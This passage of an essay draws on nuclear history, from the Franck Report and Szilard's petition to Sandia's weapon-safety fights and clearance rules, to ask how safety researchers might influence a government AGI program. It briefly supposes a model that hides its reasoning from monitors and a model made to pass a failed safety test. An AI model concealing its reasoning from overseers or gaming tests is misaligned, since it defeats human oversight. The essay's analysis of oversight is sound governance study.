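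The report went to Stimson's office with a covering note from Compton, who doubted its recommendations but urged Stimson to study it. The Scientific Panel gave its own answer on 16 June, in *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons* (Compton, Lawrence and colleagues, 1945). The panel's four members wrote that some of their fellow scientists wanted a demonstration and others wanted immediate military use to save American lives. The four were closer to the second group. They could "propose no technical demonstration likely to bring an end to the war" and saw no acceptable alternative to direct military use.

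The panel judged the demonstration by whether it would make Japan surrender. Franck and his colleagues cared more about whether it would leave the Soviet Union willing to negotiate, which the panel hardly discussed. The panel's answer also depended as much on Japanese politics as on physics, and Oppenheimer said at his 1954 security hearing that its four members "didn't know beans about the military situation in Japan". They gave Stimson a political and military recommendation, though they ended the same report by disclaiming any special competence in such problems.

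On 21 June the Interim Committee confirmed its earlier decision. The panel probably did not cause this, because the committee had chosen the target and rejected a warning two weeks before the panel reported. But the panel's report did allow officials to say that the most eminent scientists in the project agreed with them. The Franck Report also had little visible effect on policy, although a military censor did read it. On the surviving original, the censor made one full sentence unreadable and changed a passage saying that the decision should not be left to military tacticians alone.

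The dissenters lost even on a point where most of the scientists agreed, so disagreement among the scientists does not fully explain their failure. The panel wanted the government to tell the Soviet Union, France and China about the bomb before using it, and to ask for their ideas on cooperation. Many supporters of the Franck Report also wanted Stalin told. The Interim Committee accepted part of this advice and recommended that President Truman raise the matter at the Potsdam conference in July. There, Truman walked over to Stalin without his own interpreter and mentioned that the United States had a powerful new weapon, and Stalin wished him luck. Oppenheimer later said that this was "carrying casualness rather far".

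Officials had taken the panel's political judgment seriously in June, when it supported a plan they already had, but its advice was much less welcome after the war. On 17 August Stimson received the *Letter from the Scientific Panel of the Interim Committee*, in which the same four men warned that no military defence against atomic bombs was likely and urged the government to seek an international agreement. James Byrnes, by then secretary of state, sent word that this was not practical for the time being and that Oppenheimer and his colleagues should get on with their work.

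Being on the committee did not help much either. Ralph Bard, under secretary of the navy and a full member, changed his mind in late June and asked that the United States warn Japan first. Historians still dispute whether he raised this with Truman in person. The bombing went ahead without the specific warning he wanted.

### Szilard's petition

Szilard had more success than most in persuading governments. In 1939 he wrote the letter Albert Einstein signed urging Roosevelt to take the possibility of an atomic bomb seriously. In the spring of 1945 he tried to reach Truman through Byrnes, who was about to become secretary of state, but Byrnes refused to pass on his memorandum.

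Szilard then gathered signatures. His first petition, of 3 July, asked Truman to rule out using atomic bombs in the current phase of the war. According to a note accompanying *Leo Szilard's Petition to the President*, 59 people in Chicago signed it, but Szilard never submitted it and rewrote it to attract more support. The final version, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), asked Truman not to use the bomb unless he had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had refused them. It also asked him to weigh his moral responsibilities and make the decision himself. Szilard and 69 others signed it on 17 July, the day after the first atomic test.

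Most Manhattan Project staff could not have signed Szilard's petition, because the work was compartmentalized and they did not know they were building a bomb. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016) describes how officials and colleagues limited signing among the rest. At Oak Ridge, which produced uranium for the bomb, the petition spread quickly until the military stopped it on the grounds that it implied the project had a usable weapon. At Los Alamos, Edward Teller meant to collect signatures, but Oppenheimer told him that scientists had no business applying political pressure and knew too little to do it. Oppenheimer had himself given Stimson a recommendation on the use of the bomb a few weeks earlier. Many years later, Teller said he was ashamed to have listened to Oppenheimer.

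Groves insisted that Szilard's petition go through official channels. Szilard gave it to Compton, who passed it to Colonel Kenneth Nichols, who passed it to Groves. Groves kept it until August, when Stimson and Truman were still in Europe, and an assistant in Stimson's office filed it as secret. Neither Stimson nor Truman saw it. Groves had meanwhile been looking for evidence against Szilard. On 4 July he wrote to Cherwell to ask about a meeting with Szilard (Groves 1945, *Groves Seeks Evidence against Szilard*).

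Even if Truman had read the petition, he might have changed nothing. On 26 July the Allies published surrender terms, and Japan did not accept them. Truman could have said that this met Szilard's main condition, although the terms did not mention the bomb and were vague about the emperor's future, which many in Washington considered the most important point for Japan. Still, the episode shows how officials can defeat dissent sent through official channels without answering it. Groves never rejected the petition but delayed it for three weeks, which was enough.

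A dissent channel like the State Department's would keep an AGI program from delaying or withholding a researcher's warning only if it had a deadline and proof of delivery, because a warning about next week's training run would be useless a month later.

### The hydrogen bomb

In August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb. Teller and Lawrence wanted the United States to respond with a crash program to build a hydrogen bomb, then known as the Super. It would get much of its energy from fusing light atoms rather than splitting heavy ones, and no physical law limited how powerful it could be.

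By 1949, scientists had a much better way to reach the government. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 had created a General Advisory Committee of nine scientists and engineers, appointed by the president, to advise the Atomic Energy Commission. Oppenheimer chaired it, and its members saw the secret technical data. Eight of them met at the end of October 1949, and none wanted a crash program to build the hydrogen bomb. The ninth, the chemist Glenn Seaborg, was in Sweden. He had written to Oppenheimer that he deplored the prospect of such an effort but could not conclude that the country should not make it.

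In its report of 30 October, the committee gave the Super a better than even chance of working within five years if the country made an imaginative and concerted effort. But nobody had a sound design. The version under discussion might need a lot of tritium, a rare form of hydrogen, and reactors that made tritium would make less plutonium for ordinary atomic bombs. The eight members wanted more bomb material and smaller atomic weapons for the battlefield. They opposed the Super mainly because a bomb of that size would be useful only against very large targets, which meant cities.

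In one of two annexes, six members, including Oppenheimer and the president of Harvard, James Conant, wrote that the Super might become "a weapon of genocide" and should never be produced. They wanted the United States to renounce it unconditionally, as an example that might limit future wars. They thought American atomic bombs would be an adequate answer if the Soviet Union built one anyway.

Fermi and the physicist Isidor Rabi used stronger moral language but made a more conditional proposal. They called the Super "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light" and wanted Truman to tell the world that it was wrong to begin such a program. They also wanted him to invite other countries to pledge not to develop the weapon. Governments could make this pledge without agreeing on inspectors, because a foreign test could probably be detected from a distance. If another country broke the pledge,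 the United States could begin its own program and rely on its existing stockpile in the meantime.

The Atomic Energy Commission's five members split three to two against the Super. Truman then asked three officials to advise him: Dean Acheson, the secretary of state, Louis Johnson, the secretary of defence, and David Lilienthal, the commission's chairman, who was the only one with serious doubts. They met with him on 31 January 1950. According to R. Gordon Arneson, an Acheson aide, the meeting lasted seven minutes. Truman asked whether the Russians could build the weapon, heard that they could, and said the United States had no choice. He announced that work on the weapon would continue, and in March he approved plans to speed it up and prepare for production.

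#### Why near-unanimous advice failed

The committee was nearly unanimous, but American physicists as a whole were divided. Teller had studied the Super for longer than anyone, and Lawrence had enormous standing in Washington. They and their allies lobbied Lewis Strauss, one of the two commissioners in favour, and Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired the congressional committee on atomic energy. Strauss and McMahon already wanted the weapon, and support from Teller and Lawrence let them side with one group of experts instead of rejecting scientific advice altogether.

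The committee's estimate that the Super had a better than even chance of working also helped its opponents, because it suggested that the Soviet Union could probably build one too. Truman's only reported question was whether the Soviets could. Calling the weapon impossible might have ended the discussion, but it would have been dishonest.

After that the argument was about Soviet behaviour and military morality, on which the committee had no special authority. Acheson told Arneson that he had listened carefully to Oppenheimer but could not understand him: "How can you persuade a paranoid adversary to disarm 'by example'?" The Joint Chiefs of Staff thought it foolish to call one weapon more immoral than another. Fermi and Rabi's plan addressed part of Acheson's objection, since it did not rely only on setting an example, but there is little sign that Truman considered it separately. The report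 was secret until the 1970s, so the eight could not explain their reasons publicly.

Whether they were right is still disputed. Herbert York, the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, argued in *The Advisors* (1976) that the United States could safely have followed their advice, because its atomic bombs would have protected it while it caught up with any Soviet Super. Andrei Sakharov, who was designing Soviet hydrogen bombs, wrote in his *Memoirs* (1990) that Soviet leaders would have taken American restraint for a trick or a sign of weakness and pressed on. Both could be right, since York's argument doesn't depend on Soviet restraint.

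The technical objections to the hydrogen bomb ended in early 1951, when Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a workable design and Oppenheimer stopped resisting. The United States exploded its first full-scale hydrogen device in November 1952. Safety staff in an AGI program could lose their argument in the same way if they oppose a training run only because the latest model fails a test. Once someone gets the model to pass, they will have no stated objection left, even if their real worry was about something else.

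Few scientists left after losing the argument. Fermi, who had opposed the hydrogen bomb, helped with calculations for it in the summer of 1950. *Are you really in a race?* (Belfield 2022) treats the hydrogen bomb as a case of scientists giving up their power too easily. It cites Daniel Ellsberg, the former nuclear war planner who leaked the Pentagon Papers. The only person Ellsberg knew to have left over the hydrogen bomb was his father, who designed factories and kept his reason to himself. Belfield thinks that leaving, or threatening to leave, could have been a powerful way to influence the program. That might have been true in 1950, when nobody had yet worked out how to build a hydrogen bomb. In July 1945, work on the atomic bomb was nearly finished, and the Army could have managed without most of the people who objected.

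### Sakharov and the Soviet tests

Sakharov had even less formal protection than the American scientists, but he was very valuable to the state. In November 1955, after a successful test of a hydrogen bomb he had helped design, he proposed a toast to such bombs exploding only over test sites and never over cities. Marshal Nedelin, the senior officer present, answered with a coarse joke in which an old man prays for strength and guidance, and his wife tells him to pray only for strength because she can do the guiding herself. Sakharov took the joke to mean that the scientists were to supply the weapon and leave its use to others.

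He first objected to fallout. In the late 1950s he calculated that every megaton exploded in the atmosphere would kill about 10,000 people over many generations. In 1958, when the Soviet Union was about to resume testing after a short pause, he persuaded Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet bomb program, to fly to Yalta and appeal to Khrushchev, but the appeal failed.

The best-known clash came on 10 July 1961, when Khrushchev called the leading weapons scientists to the Kremlin and told them that the Soviet Union would end a nearly three-year moratorium on tests. Sakharov passed him a note arguing that new tests would mainly help the Americans, who had more to learn from them, and would endanger the talks on a test ban. At the meal afterwards, Khrushchev told everyone that Sakharov was a good scientist but was meddling in politics, and that he himself would be "a jellyfish"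 if he listened to such people. Nobody at the table supported Sakharov. The tests resumed in September, and Sakharov went on to help build the largest bomb ever exploded, which the Soviet Union tested that October.

In 1962 Sakharov made a much smaller request. Two Soviet laboratories had produced very similar bombs, and he wanted the government to test only one, since the second test would add fallout and almost no knowledge. Efim Slavsky, the minister in charge of nuclear weapons, refused to cancel it. Sakharov telephoned Khrushchev, who referred him to a deputy, and the second bomb went off the next day. Sakharov wrote in his *Memoirs* that he put his head on his desk and wept. His request was almost purely technical, and granting it would not have weakened the country militarily, but the rival laboratory wanted its own test and Slavsky had already promised it one.

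#### His part in the test ban

Sakharov had what he considered his one success that same year. Talks on a complete test ban were stuck because underground explosions could look like small earthquakes, and the Soviet Union would not let in enough inspectors to satisfy the Americans. Viktor Adamsky, a colleague in Sakharov's department, reminded him of Eisenhower's 1959 proposal to ban tests everywhere except underground. Sakharov took the idea to Slavsky, who promised to mention it to a deputy foreign minister and later told him that people at the top were very interested. Khrushchev publicly accepted a partial ban in July 1963, and the three powers signed the treaty in Moscow on 5 August.

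In his *Memoirs*, Sakharov said he was proud of having contributed to the partial test ban but did not claim to have invented the idea. He was not present when Khrushchev made the decision, so he could not have known how much his message influenced it. Khrushchev also knew of the idea independently of him, because the Americans and British had formally offered a partial ban again in August 1962.

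Historians disagree about how much influence scientists had. In *Unarmed Forces* (1999), Matthew Evangelista argues that Soviet scientists and their Western contacts helped persuade Soviet leaders to accept arms control, and he takes Sakharov's and Adamsky's efforts seriously. Vojtech Mastny's *The 1963 Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2008) focuses on Khrushchev's relations with Washington and his quarrel with China. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had also given Khrushchev a strong reason to want an agreement. The most plausible view is that Sakharov helped revive an available idea when his government was starting to need one, which was a real contribution but a much smaller one than changing Khrushchev's mind.

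Sakharov lost his influence after his essay on peace and intellectual freedom appeared abroad in 1968 and the authorities barred him from secret work.

### Timing, rivals and the kind of request

The same scientists were far more persuasive when they proposed a weapon than when they asked for restraint. Szilard helped start the American program in 1939 but could not get a petition to Truman's desk six years later. Teller and Lawrence, who were also insiders, got much of what they wanted in 1950. Scientists could rarely slow a program down, but anyone who looks only at the dissenters will underestimate how much scientists can influence one.

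Belfield thinks the atomic scientists brought the bomb forward by perhaps a decade, because the United States would probably not have made such an effort without their advocacy. The figure is speculative. Large-scale funding came only after October 1941, and Oppenheimer gave much of the credit to British scientists and their government, who had studied the problem and were convinced that a bomb was worth pursuing. A commenter on Belfield's essay objects that the scientists' fear of a German bomb was reasonable at the time. That is true, but it does not change the lesson about timing. In 1939 Szilard was asking officials to consider something new to them, whereas by 1945 he was asking them to give up the return on an enormous investment.

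Bohr is a counterexample, because he spoke early and still failed. His timing helped him get a hearing from both Roosevelt and Churchill. They rejected his advice because he wanted them to reverse their approach to the Soviet Union in the middle of a war, and because Churchill distrusted him. The partial test ban required much less. Each side could keep developing weapons through underground tests, the Americans had already agreed, and neither government had to let in inspectors.

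Officials usually welcomed technical advice from scientists. Physicists helped the Army choose targets and the height at which the bombs would explode, and Oppenheimer wrote to Groves's deputy about precautions against radiation. Officials were much less willing to take advice on whether to build or use a weapon. Sakharov's failure to stop the duplicate test shows that they can refuse even a technical request if it threatens someone's budget or pride. Targeting was also only partly a technical matter, and Stimson, a lawyer, saved Kyoto by striking it off a list that officers and scientists had drawn up.

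A rival expert hurt the dissenters most when officials were already inclined to go ahead. In 1963 Teller testified against the test ban, but the president and most of the public supported it, and the Senate approved it. So a safety researcher considering an AGI program should find out which other experts its leaders listen to and what those leaders already want. If a respected colleague tells them the system is ready, a warning will probably do little unless someone in authority is already looking for a reason to wait.

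### Where nuclear weapons are a poor guide to AGI

The nuclear record may understate the influence AI safety researchers would have inside a government program. An atomic bomb did what its designers meant it to do, so scientists who opposed using it were disputing a decision that politicians could claim as their own. Many AI safety researchers would be warning that a system might not do what the politicians wanted, and a program's director has more reason to listen to that. But it would also be harder to separate technical questions from strategic ones. Whether to train a more capable model before anyone understands the current one's faults is both, so researchers and politicians would each try to claim the decision.

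AI safety researchers might also have more power than the bomb physicists did to influence decisions by withholding their work. The Army needed few physicists to drop a finished bomb, but an AGI program would keep changing its systems and would need people who understood them. The researchers could lose this advantage if AI took over much of the research, possibly just when the decisions mattered most.

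Other differences make restraint look harder with AGI. Fermi and Rabi could recommend a pledge without inspectors because a hydrogen bomb test would be hard to hide, and the test ban left out the explosions that were hardest to detect. A training run produces no comparable signal for outsiders to detect. The General Advisory Committee could also argue that the American stockpile of atomic bombs would deter the Soviet Union if restraint failed. Leaders who expect the first AGI to give its owner a decisive advantage would think they had no such protection, and a rival's possible success would alarm them even more than the prospect of a Soviet hydrogen bomb alarmed Truman.

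There were few decisions about the bomb, and the president could settle most of them in a meeting. An AGI program would require many smaller ones, about permissions, monitoring and which test results were good enough to proceed. Few of these would reach a head of state, so an insider might have more influence over them than Bohr or Oppenheimer had over the bomb. The closest parallel in the nuclear programs may be the engineers who tried to stop finished weapons from going off by accident.

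## Whether safety engineers inside the weapons laboratories got their fixes adopted

The engineers who tried to prevent accidental nuclear explosions asked for much less than the scientists who had opposed the hydrogen bomb, and no general wanted such an accident. Safety researchers in an AGI program would mostly do technical work like that of the engineers.

A nuclear weapon must always work when the president orders its use and must never go off at any other time. These requirements conflict, because any switch or lock that prevents an unwanted explosion is one more part that could fail in a war. Military officers mostly worried that a bomb would not work, while the safety engineers worried about fires, crashes and unauthorized use.

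### Coded locks

In an early study, *On the Risk of an Accidental or Unauthorized Nuclear Detonation* (1958), Fred Iklé proposed locks on the weapons themselves and wider use of sensors that would stop a warhead from firing outside the conditions of a real attack. Iklé was an analyst at RAND, a research institute that worked mainly for the Air Force. Sandia National Laboratories, which designs the non-nuclear parts of American weapons, was already working on such sensors. *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (Stevens, 2001) reports that existing weapons got them between 1959 and 1961.

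The lock became the permissive action link, which prevents anyone from arming a weapon without the right code. It was first meant to stop unauthorised use of American weapons deployed with NATO allies. Congress's atomic energy committee and President Kennedy's White House pushed for it. In June 1962 Kennedy issued Memorandum No. 160, which The President and the Bomb's *Document Library* lists as an order on permissive links for nuclear weapons in NATO.

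The military objected to locks on weapons. Jack Howard of Sandia recalled that when he demonstrated an early lock to officers, they called it an interesting solution to a problem they did not have. The Joint Chiefs of Staff argued that no single device could increase both safety and readiness.

The military had some reason to distrust safety devices. Batteries in the early locks ran down without warning, and then nobody could unlock the weapon. In the mid-1960s, a safety mechanism from the Livermore laboratory left the Navy with almost no confidence that one type of submarine warhead would work. Livermore spent four years trying to repair the mechanism, and the Navy had to replace all the warheads of that type.

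Sandia's engineers accepted that they had to compromise. Sandia Corporation's *Nuclear Weapon Safety* (1961) recommended improvements that would keep a satisfactory balance between safety in peacetime and use in war. The Strategic Air Command, which ran the long-range bombers, still kept coded locks out of its bombs for almost twenty years. Weapons in NATO got the locks first, where a president wanted to control who could fire them.

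### Strong links and weak links

A coded lock does little to protect a bomb in a burning aircraft. In January 1961 a B-52 broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs. The physicist Sidney Drell later wrote that a single switch in one of them prevented a full nuclear explosion. A former Sandia engineer counted more than thirty other incidents in which the same type of switch had moved by accident.

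Bombers also crashed at Palomares in Spain in 1966 and near Thule in Greenland in 1968. Most nuclear weapons contain plutonium surrounded by ordinary high explosive, and in both crashes the explosive in several bombs detonated and scattered plutonium. Neither crash caused a nuclear explosion, because that requires the explosive to go off at many points at once.

After Thule, Carl Walske, who chaired the committee linking the military with the Atomic Energy Commission, worked out stricter standards with a group of Sandia engineers. From March 1968, the chance of an accidental nuclear explosion had to be no more than one in a billion over a weapon's life in normal conditions, and one in a million for each accident. Earlier requirements had often set the limit at "one in a million" without specifying what the figure applied to. Stevens pointed out that if it applied to each weapon, a stockpile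 of 10,000 would have a risk of about one in a hundred.

Sandia created a safety department that year and put Stevens in charge of it. Another group, under Stan Spray, burned and crushed weapon parts to see how they failed. It found that melted solder could flow back and reconnect a broken circuit, and that charred circuit boards could conduct electricity. Eric Schlosser's *Command and Control* (2013), the best-known history of these events, attributes the conductivity to the fibreglass in the boards, but Spray later said the material that encased the parts caused it.

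By 1972 Sandia had a design to meet the new standards. Drell led the panel that described it in the House Armed Services Committee's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990):

- A barrier encloses the parts that fire the detonators and keeps out stray electricity.
- Two strong links are the only way for power to get through the barrier. They are switches tough enough to stay open in a crash or fire. One closes only when it receives a coded signal from the crew, and the other only when the weapon moves as it would in a real attack.
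- A weak link is a part the bomb needs in order to explode, such as a capacitor, which stores electric charge. It fails at a lower temperature than the strong links, so a fire disables the bomb before it can destroy the switches.

Tests suggested that a single strong link would fail in fewer than one accident in a thousand. If the two strong links fail independently, both would fail in fewer than one accident in a million, which meets Walske's limit. This estimate would be wrong if the same fire could defeat both links, which the weak link is partly there to prevent. Drell's panel still warned that nobody could confirm such odds for every possible accident.

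Spray could burn a circuit board and see which path the current took, but AI researchers cannot yet divide a model into parts and show that each will fail less than once in a thousand times.

Preventing the scattering of plutonium needed a different fix. Ordinary high explosive can detonate when it hits something at about 100 miles an hour. The insensitive explosive that Sandia and Los Alamos recommended in 1972 has to hit at 1,200 or more. But it has only about two-thirds of the energy, so a warhead that uses it has to be larger and heavier. The strong and weak links added little weight and were fairly cheap, so they were much easier to accept, at least in new weapons.

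### Bob Peurifoy's warnings

Bob Peurifoy became Sandia's director of weapon development in September 1973. He had worked there for about twenty years but did not know about many of the accidents, because he had no access to the reports. He then read them and concluded that the country was "living on borrowed time". He required every new design to use the strong and weak links. He also asked his superior, Glenn Fowler, to help him get older weapons modified or retired.

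In February 1974 safety engineers at Sandia briefed the laboratory's managers, whose reactions, according to Stevens, ranged from indifference to direct opposition. Some managers thought that asking for changes would suggest Sandia had made mistakes. They also expected new weapons to replace the old ones and preferred to spend the money on research. In April Fowler and Peurifoy briefed Major General Ernest Graves at the Atomic Energy Commission, who did nothing.

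That autumn Fowler put the warning in writing. His letter, which Sandia's *Final Development Report for the B61-7 Bomb* reprints, recommended modifying or retiring many of the bombs and missiles that aircraft carried. Peurifoy said the letter caused "fireworks" in Washington, because officials could no longer deny that they knew. Donald Cotter, an official who had once worked at Sandia, insisted that the weapons were safe and asked the engineers who they thought they were. The government responded with a series of studies.

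Starting in 1975, Spray showed his damaged circuit boards to anyone who would come. Stevens estimated that about 5,000 people had attended the briefings by 1990, although most worked at Sandia. Spray remembered his audiences as generally receptive, but Stevens wrote that Cotter and Graves were so angry that their comments "defied reason". Both accounts may be right, since most of those who attended did not have to defend an earlier decision.

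#### Why the old weapons stayed

The Mark 28 bomb, which dated from the late 1950s, topped a list of dangerous weapons that Sandia gave the Pentagon in 1977. Two years later the Pentagon agreed to modify it as long as this did not interfere with buying new weapons. Work began in 1984 and stopped a year later when the money ran out. Fowler's letter also covered the warhead of the SRAM-A, a short-range missile that entered service in the early 1970s. In 1988 the Strategic Air Command was still loading about a thousand of these missiles onto bombers on alert, which stood fuelled and ready to take off.

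The military delayed the changes partly because it preferred new weapons, thought the old ones were safe enough, and did not want civilians interfering with them. It could have paid for the changes. Schlosser gives an estimate of $360 million for modifying the Air Force's two most widely used bombs. In 1979 the Air Force planned to spend at least $10 billion, nearly 28 times as much, on fitting B-52s with cruise missiles.

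Two accidents in September 1980 should have helped Peurifoy. At Grand Forks, North Dakota, a B-52 loaded with nuclear weapons caught fire, and the wind happened to blow the flames away from the weapons. Livermore's director later told a closed Senate hearing that with a different wind the result could have been worse than Chernobyl. Three days after the fire, a fuel leak led to an explosion that threw a nuclear warhead out of a missile silo near Damascus, Arkansas.

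The Air Force improved its fire-fighting and changed how crews started engines during alerts, but it did not modify the weapons. It later cited its better procedures as a reason modifications were unnecessary. After an accident at an AGI program, leaders who wanted to keep using a faulty system might similarly add monitoring and say they had dealt with the problem.

#### What Peurifoy could refuse

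Peurifoy had much more success with new weapons, because they could not enter the stockpile without his signature and he refused to sign for any that lacked the new safety devices. When the Strategic Air Command finally accepted coded locks, its bombers needed new control boxes from Sandia. Peurifoy quietly had a generator for the strong links' coded signal added to them.

Peurifoy said the first bomb with the new design dated from 1976, while the House Armed Services Committee's panel said 1977. By 1990, 52% of the stockpile had the new design.

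The imagined ten insiders at a careless AI company could install only safeguards that barely inconvenienced their colleagues. Peurifoy could insist on more because he could veto new weapons by withholding his required signature. A safety researcher joining an AGI program might ask for the same power over new models. It would be more useful there than it was at Sandia because AI developers replace their leading models much more often. Weapons stayed in service for decades, so Peurifoy's veto took years to affect most of the stockpile.

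### The Drell Panel

By the mid-1980s Peurifoy was getting his concerns into official reviews. He served as a technical adviser to a presidential task group that reported in 1985. Its members were distressed that the government had known in 1973 how to make the stockpile safer but did not begin modifying weapons until 1984.

In 1988 he helped recruit Gordon Moe to lead a review for the Energy Department. Moe had worked at Sandia and then in the Nixon and Ford White Houses, and he no longer depended on any of the agencies for his career. Moe used the SRAM-A as an example of failed management, but most of the officials he briefed did nothing.

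Senator John Glenn happened to visit Sandia in April 1989, and Peurifoy got half an hour with him. Glenn took Peurifoy's concerns to James Watkins, the energy secretary, who had never heard of them. Watkins raised them with Dick Cheney, the defence secretary, which led to another study. When energy officials tried to mention the SRAM-A in a safety report to President George H. W. Bush, Pentagon officials delayed the report for more than three months.

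In May 1990 *The Washington Post* published a series of articles on unsafe weapons, and the Senate held hearings. Energy Department officials testified that all the weapons were now safe, but the directors of the three weapons laboratories undercut them, as the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Warhead Safety Problems Cited* (1990) reported. After sixteen years of internal warnings had failed to get the SRAM-A taken off the alert bombers, a few weeks of publicity led Cheney to remove it on 8 June.

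The House Armed Services Committee, joined by its Senate counterpart, asked three physicists for an independent review that summer. Drell led it. The other two were Charles Townes, a co-inventor of the laser, and John Foster, a former director of Livermore who had also run research at the Pentagon. They had access to secret information, and the Energy Department promised full cooperation. They received briefings and visited a submarine base in Georgia and a bomber base in North Dakota, but had no time to see the Army's weapons in the field. Congress published their report in December 1990 without its classified section on individual weapons.

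#### What the panel found

The panel praised the military's care in handling weapons and noted that there had never been an accidental nuclear explosion. But nearly half the stockpile lacked the strong and weak links, and only a quarter had insensitive explosive. Faster computers had also let the laboratories simulate accidents in three dimensions. The simulations showed that, for some warheads, an unintended nuclear explosion was more likely than people had believed.

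The panel saw no technical reason to delay fitting the links to all weapons, or the safer explosive to all bombs and cruise missiles carried on aircraft. It blamed much of the delay on who made the decisions. The military service that would use a weapon always chaired the committee that reviewed its safety, and most of the members reported to that service. A one-star admiral chaired another safety committee that included some two-star officers, so he risked his career by disagreeing with them. The Energy Department's top nuclear weapons post had lacked a permanent holder for more than three years.

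Drell and his colleagues wanted teams from outside each weapon's design group to look for faults and take unresolved disputes directly to the two cabinet secretaries. They also wanted to reverse the burden of proof, so that a weapon's supporters would have to show it was safe. An AGI program could copy both proposals, though it would need enough experts with security clearances who were not already building the system.

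The panel was most troubled by the Trident II, a new submarine missile. In 1983 officials had chosen ordinary explosive over a safer type for its W88 warhead and placed the warheads around a rocket motor that could itself detonate. Using the safer explosive would have meant giving up one of the missile's eight warheads, perhaps 10% of its range, or some explosive power. Officials thought accidents at sea and at isolated bases were too unlikely to justify that loss. The panel asked for an urgent review but did not say which choice was right.

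| Weapon | Main concern | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| SRAM-A missile | No strong and weak links, on bombers near runways | Cheney took it off alert in June 1990 and made this permanent in December |
| Mark 28 bomb | No strong and weak links | The military resumed modifications in 1988 and retired the last bombs in 1991 |
| Nuclear artillery shells | Danger of accidental detonation | The government modified them quickly, before the panel reported |
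| Trident II with W88 warhead | Ordinary explosive close to a rocket motor that can detonate | The Navy kept it in service with the same kind of explosive |

### Persistence and pressure

Schlosser presents the changes as Peurifoy's victory and says Peurifoy had achieved his goals by the time he retired in 1991. The panel's figures suggest that a lot was still undone a few months before then. The Los Alamos Study Group, an activist group that follows the weapons laboratories, judged in *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1995) that most of the panel's concerns had been resolved, largely because the government had retired the weapons. Many of those retirements came with the end of the Cold War. In September 1991 Bush took all the strategic bombers off alert, so the campaign against the SRAM-A may have brought the missile's removal forward by only about fifteen months.

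Peurifoy's influence on new weapons was probably more important. Spray and Moe both thought nothing would have changed without him. They were his allies, but given the opposition from Sandia's own managers, someone else in his post could plausibly have let the matter drop.

It is less clear how much danger he prevented. In his *Assessment of the Safety of US Nuclear Weapons*, the Livermore physicist Ray Kidder told Congress that the weapons' nuclear safety record was "perfect". That is true, but a perfect record is weak evidence about rare disasters. By the late 1960s, 23 weapons had been directly exposed to fire without a nuclear explosion. Even if each had a one-in-twenty chance of causing one, there would be about a 31% chance that none did. Kidder himself did not think the record settled the matter. In a safety report card reprinted in *Nuclear warhead safety* (1991), he gave 12 of 30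 types of weapon a D, his lowest grade.

For the older weapons, outside pressure was decisive, but insiders made that pressure possible. Stevens credited the end of the SRAM-A's alert duty to commitment, perseverance, knowledge of how the system worked, luck and "a leak to the media". Journalists and senators could not have tested the circuit boards themselves, but Sandia had fifteen years of evidence ready when Congress wanted it. A secret AGI program would need people who kept such evidence, and a lawful way for Congress to learn that the evidence existed.

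Peurifoy never resigned or campaigned in public while he worked at Sandia. He later told Schlosser that he regretted not being braver. Moe thought Peurifoy would have lost his clearances and his power over new weapons if he had left, and the old ones might not have been withdrawn any sooner. That seems right for the years when Sandia was designing many new weapons.

But Peurifoy could have appealed to more senior officials without leaving Sandia. In the early 1970s Moe worked on nuclear weapons for the National Security Council under Henry Kissinger, through whom Meselson had reached Nixon. Moe said he would have tried to get the White House's attention if anyone from Sandia had told him about the problem then, but nobody did. Fowler and Peurifoy had taken their case to a general whose agency was responsible for the weapons, and when he ignored it they wrote a letter.

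## What a clearance lets a researcher say

Bob Peurifoy and Glenn Fowler took their warnings to officials with clearances, who could ignore the warnings for years. A researcher in an AGI program could find it just as hard to warn anyone without a clearance. In the United States, the rules on whom they may tell would apply before they saw any classified information.

### The form and the working day

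Before receiving classified information, a researcher signs the U.S. government's *Classified Information Nondisclosure Agreement* (Standard Form 312). Nearly 5 million people with clearances were subject to the agreement when officials revised it in 2013, according to FAS's *DNI Issues New Classified Information Nondisclosure Agreement*.

The signer promises never to pass classified information to anyone without first verifying that the government has authorised that person to receive it, or getting written permission. The promise covers conversations, unmarked documents, and information that officials are still deciding whether to classify. A researcher who discovers that a model can hide its reasoning from monitors may therefore be unable to share the finding even before officials have classified it. Anyone in doubt has to ask an authorised official.

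Someone who breaks the agreement can lose their clearance and their job, and the government can claim any money they made from the disclosure. They may also have committed a crime under laws such as the Espionage Act. A single offence under that Act can bring ten years in prison, and courts have not accepted the public interest as a defence to it.

Nothing in the form stops a signer from calling the program a bad idea. Talking about research is harder day to day, because useful conversation tends to reveal results. A cleared researcher at dinner with former colleagues could discuss their published papers, but could not tell them that the program had tried one of their methods and seen it fail. Even advising them not to spend another year on the method might reveal that result.

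When researchers leave, they return all classified material and sign a statement promising to tell the FBI if any unauthorised person tries to get secrets from them. Their duty of silence continues until the government releases them from it in writing.

### Prepublication review

People with access to the most sensitive intelligence sign another agreement, Standard Form 4414. They promise to submit any writing that contains such intelligence, describes activities related to it or might derive from it, and the duty extends to fiction. Many agencies have their own review rules as well. Judge Niemeyer (2021), in *Edgar v. Haines*, described those of four agencies:

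| Agency | What former staff must submit | Time for review |
|---|---|---|
| CIA | Anything that mentions the CIA, or intelligence on subjects where they had access to secrets | Usually 30 days, longer for long or complex work |
| Department of Defense (now the Department of War) | Official information on military matters, national security or other subjects of significant concern to the department | Authors should allow at least 10 working days for an article and 30 for a book |
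| National Security Agency | Anything they are not sure is unclassified and approved for release | A goal of 25 days |
| Office of the Director of National Intelligence | Anything that discusses the office, the intelligence agencies or national security | 30 days, as priorities and resources allow |

How freely a researcher could speak after leaving would therefore depend partly on which agency ran the AGI program. Under the last agency's rule, a former employee would have to submit almost any essay on whether governments should build AGI for review, even one based entirely on newspapers.

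#### Frank Snepp's book

The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Snepp v. United States* (1980). Frank Snepp had worked for the CIA in Vietnam and promised to let the agency review anything he wrote about it before publication. He published a book without submitting it. For the purposes of the lawsuit, the government conceded that the book contained no classified information.

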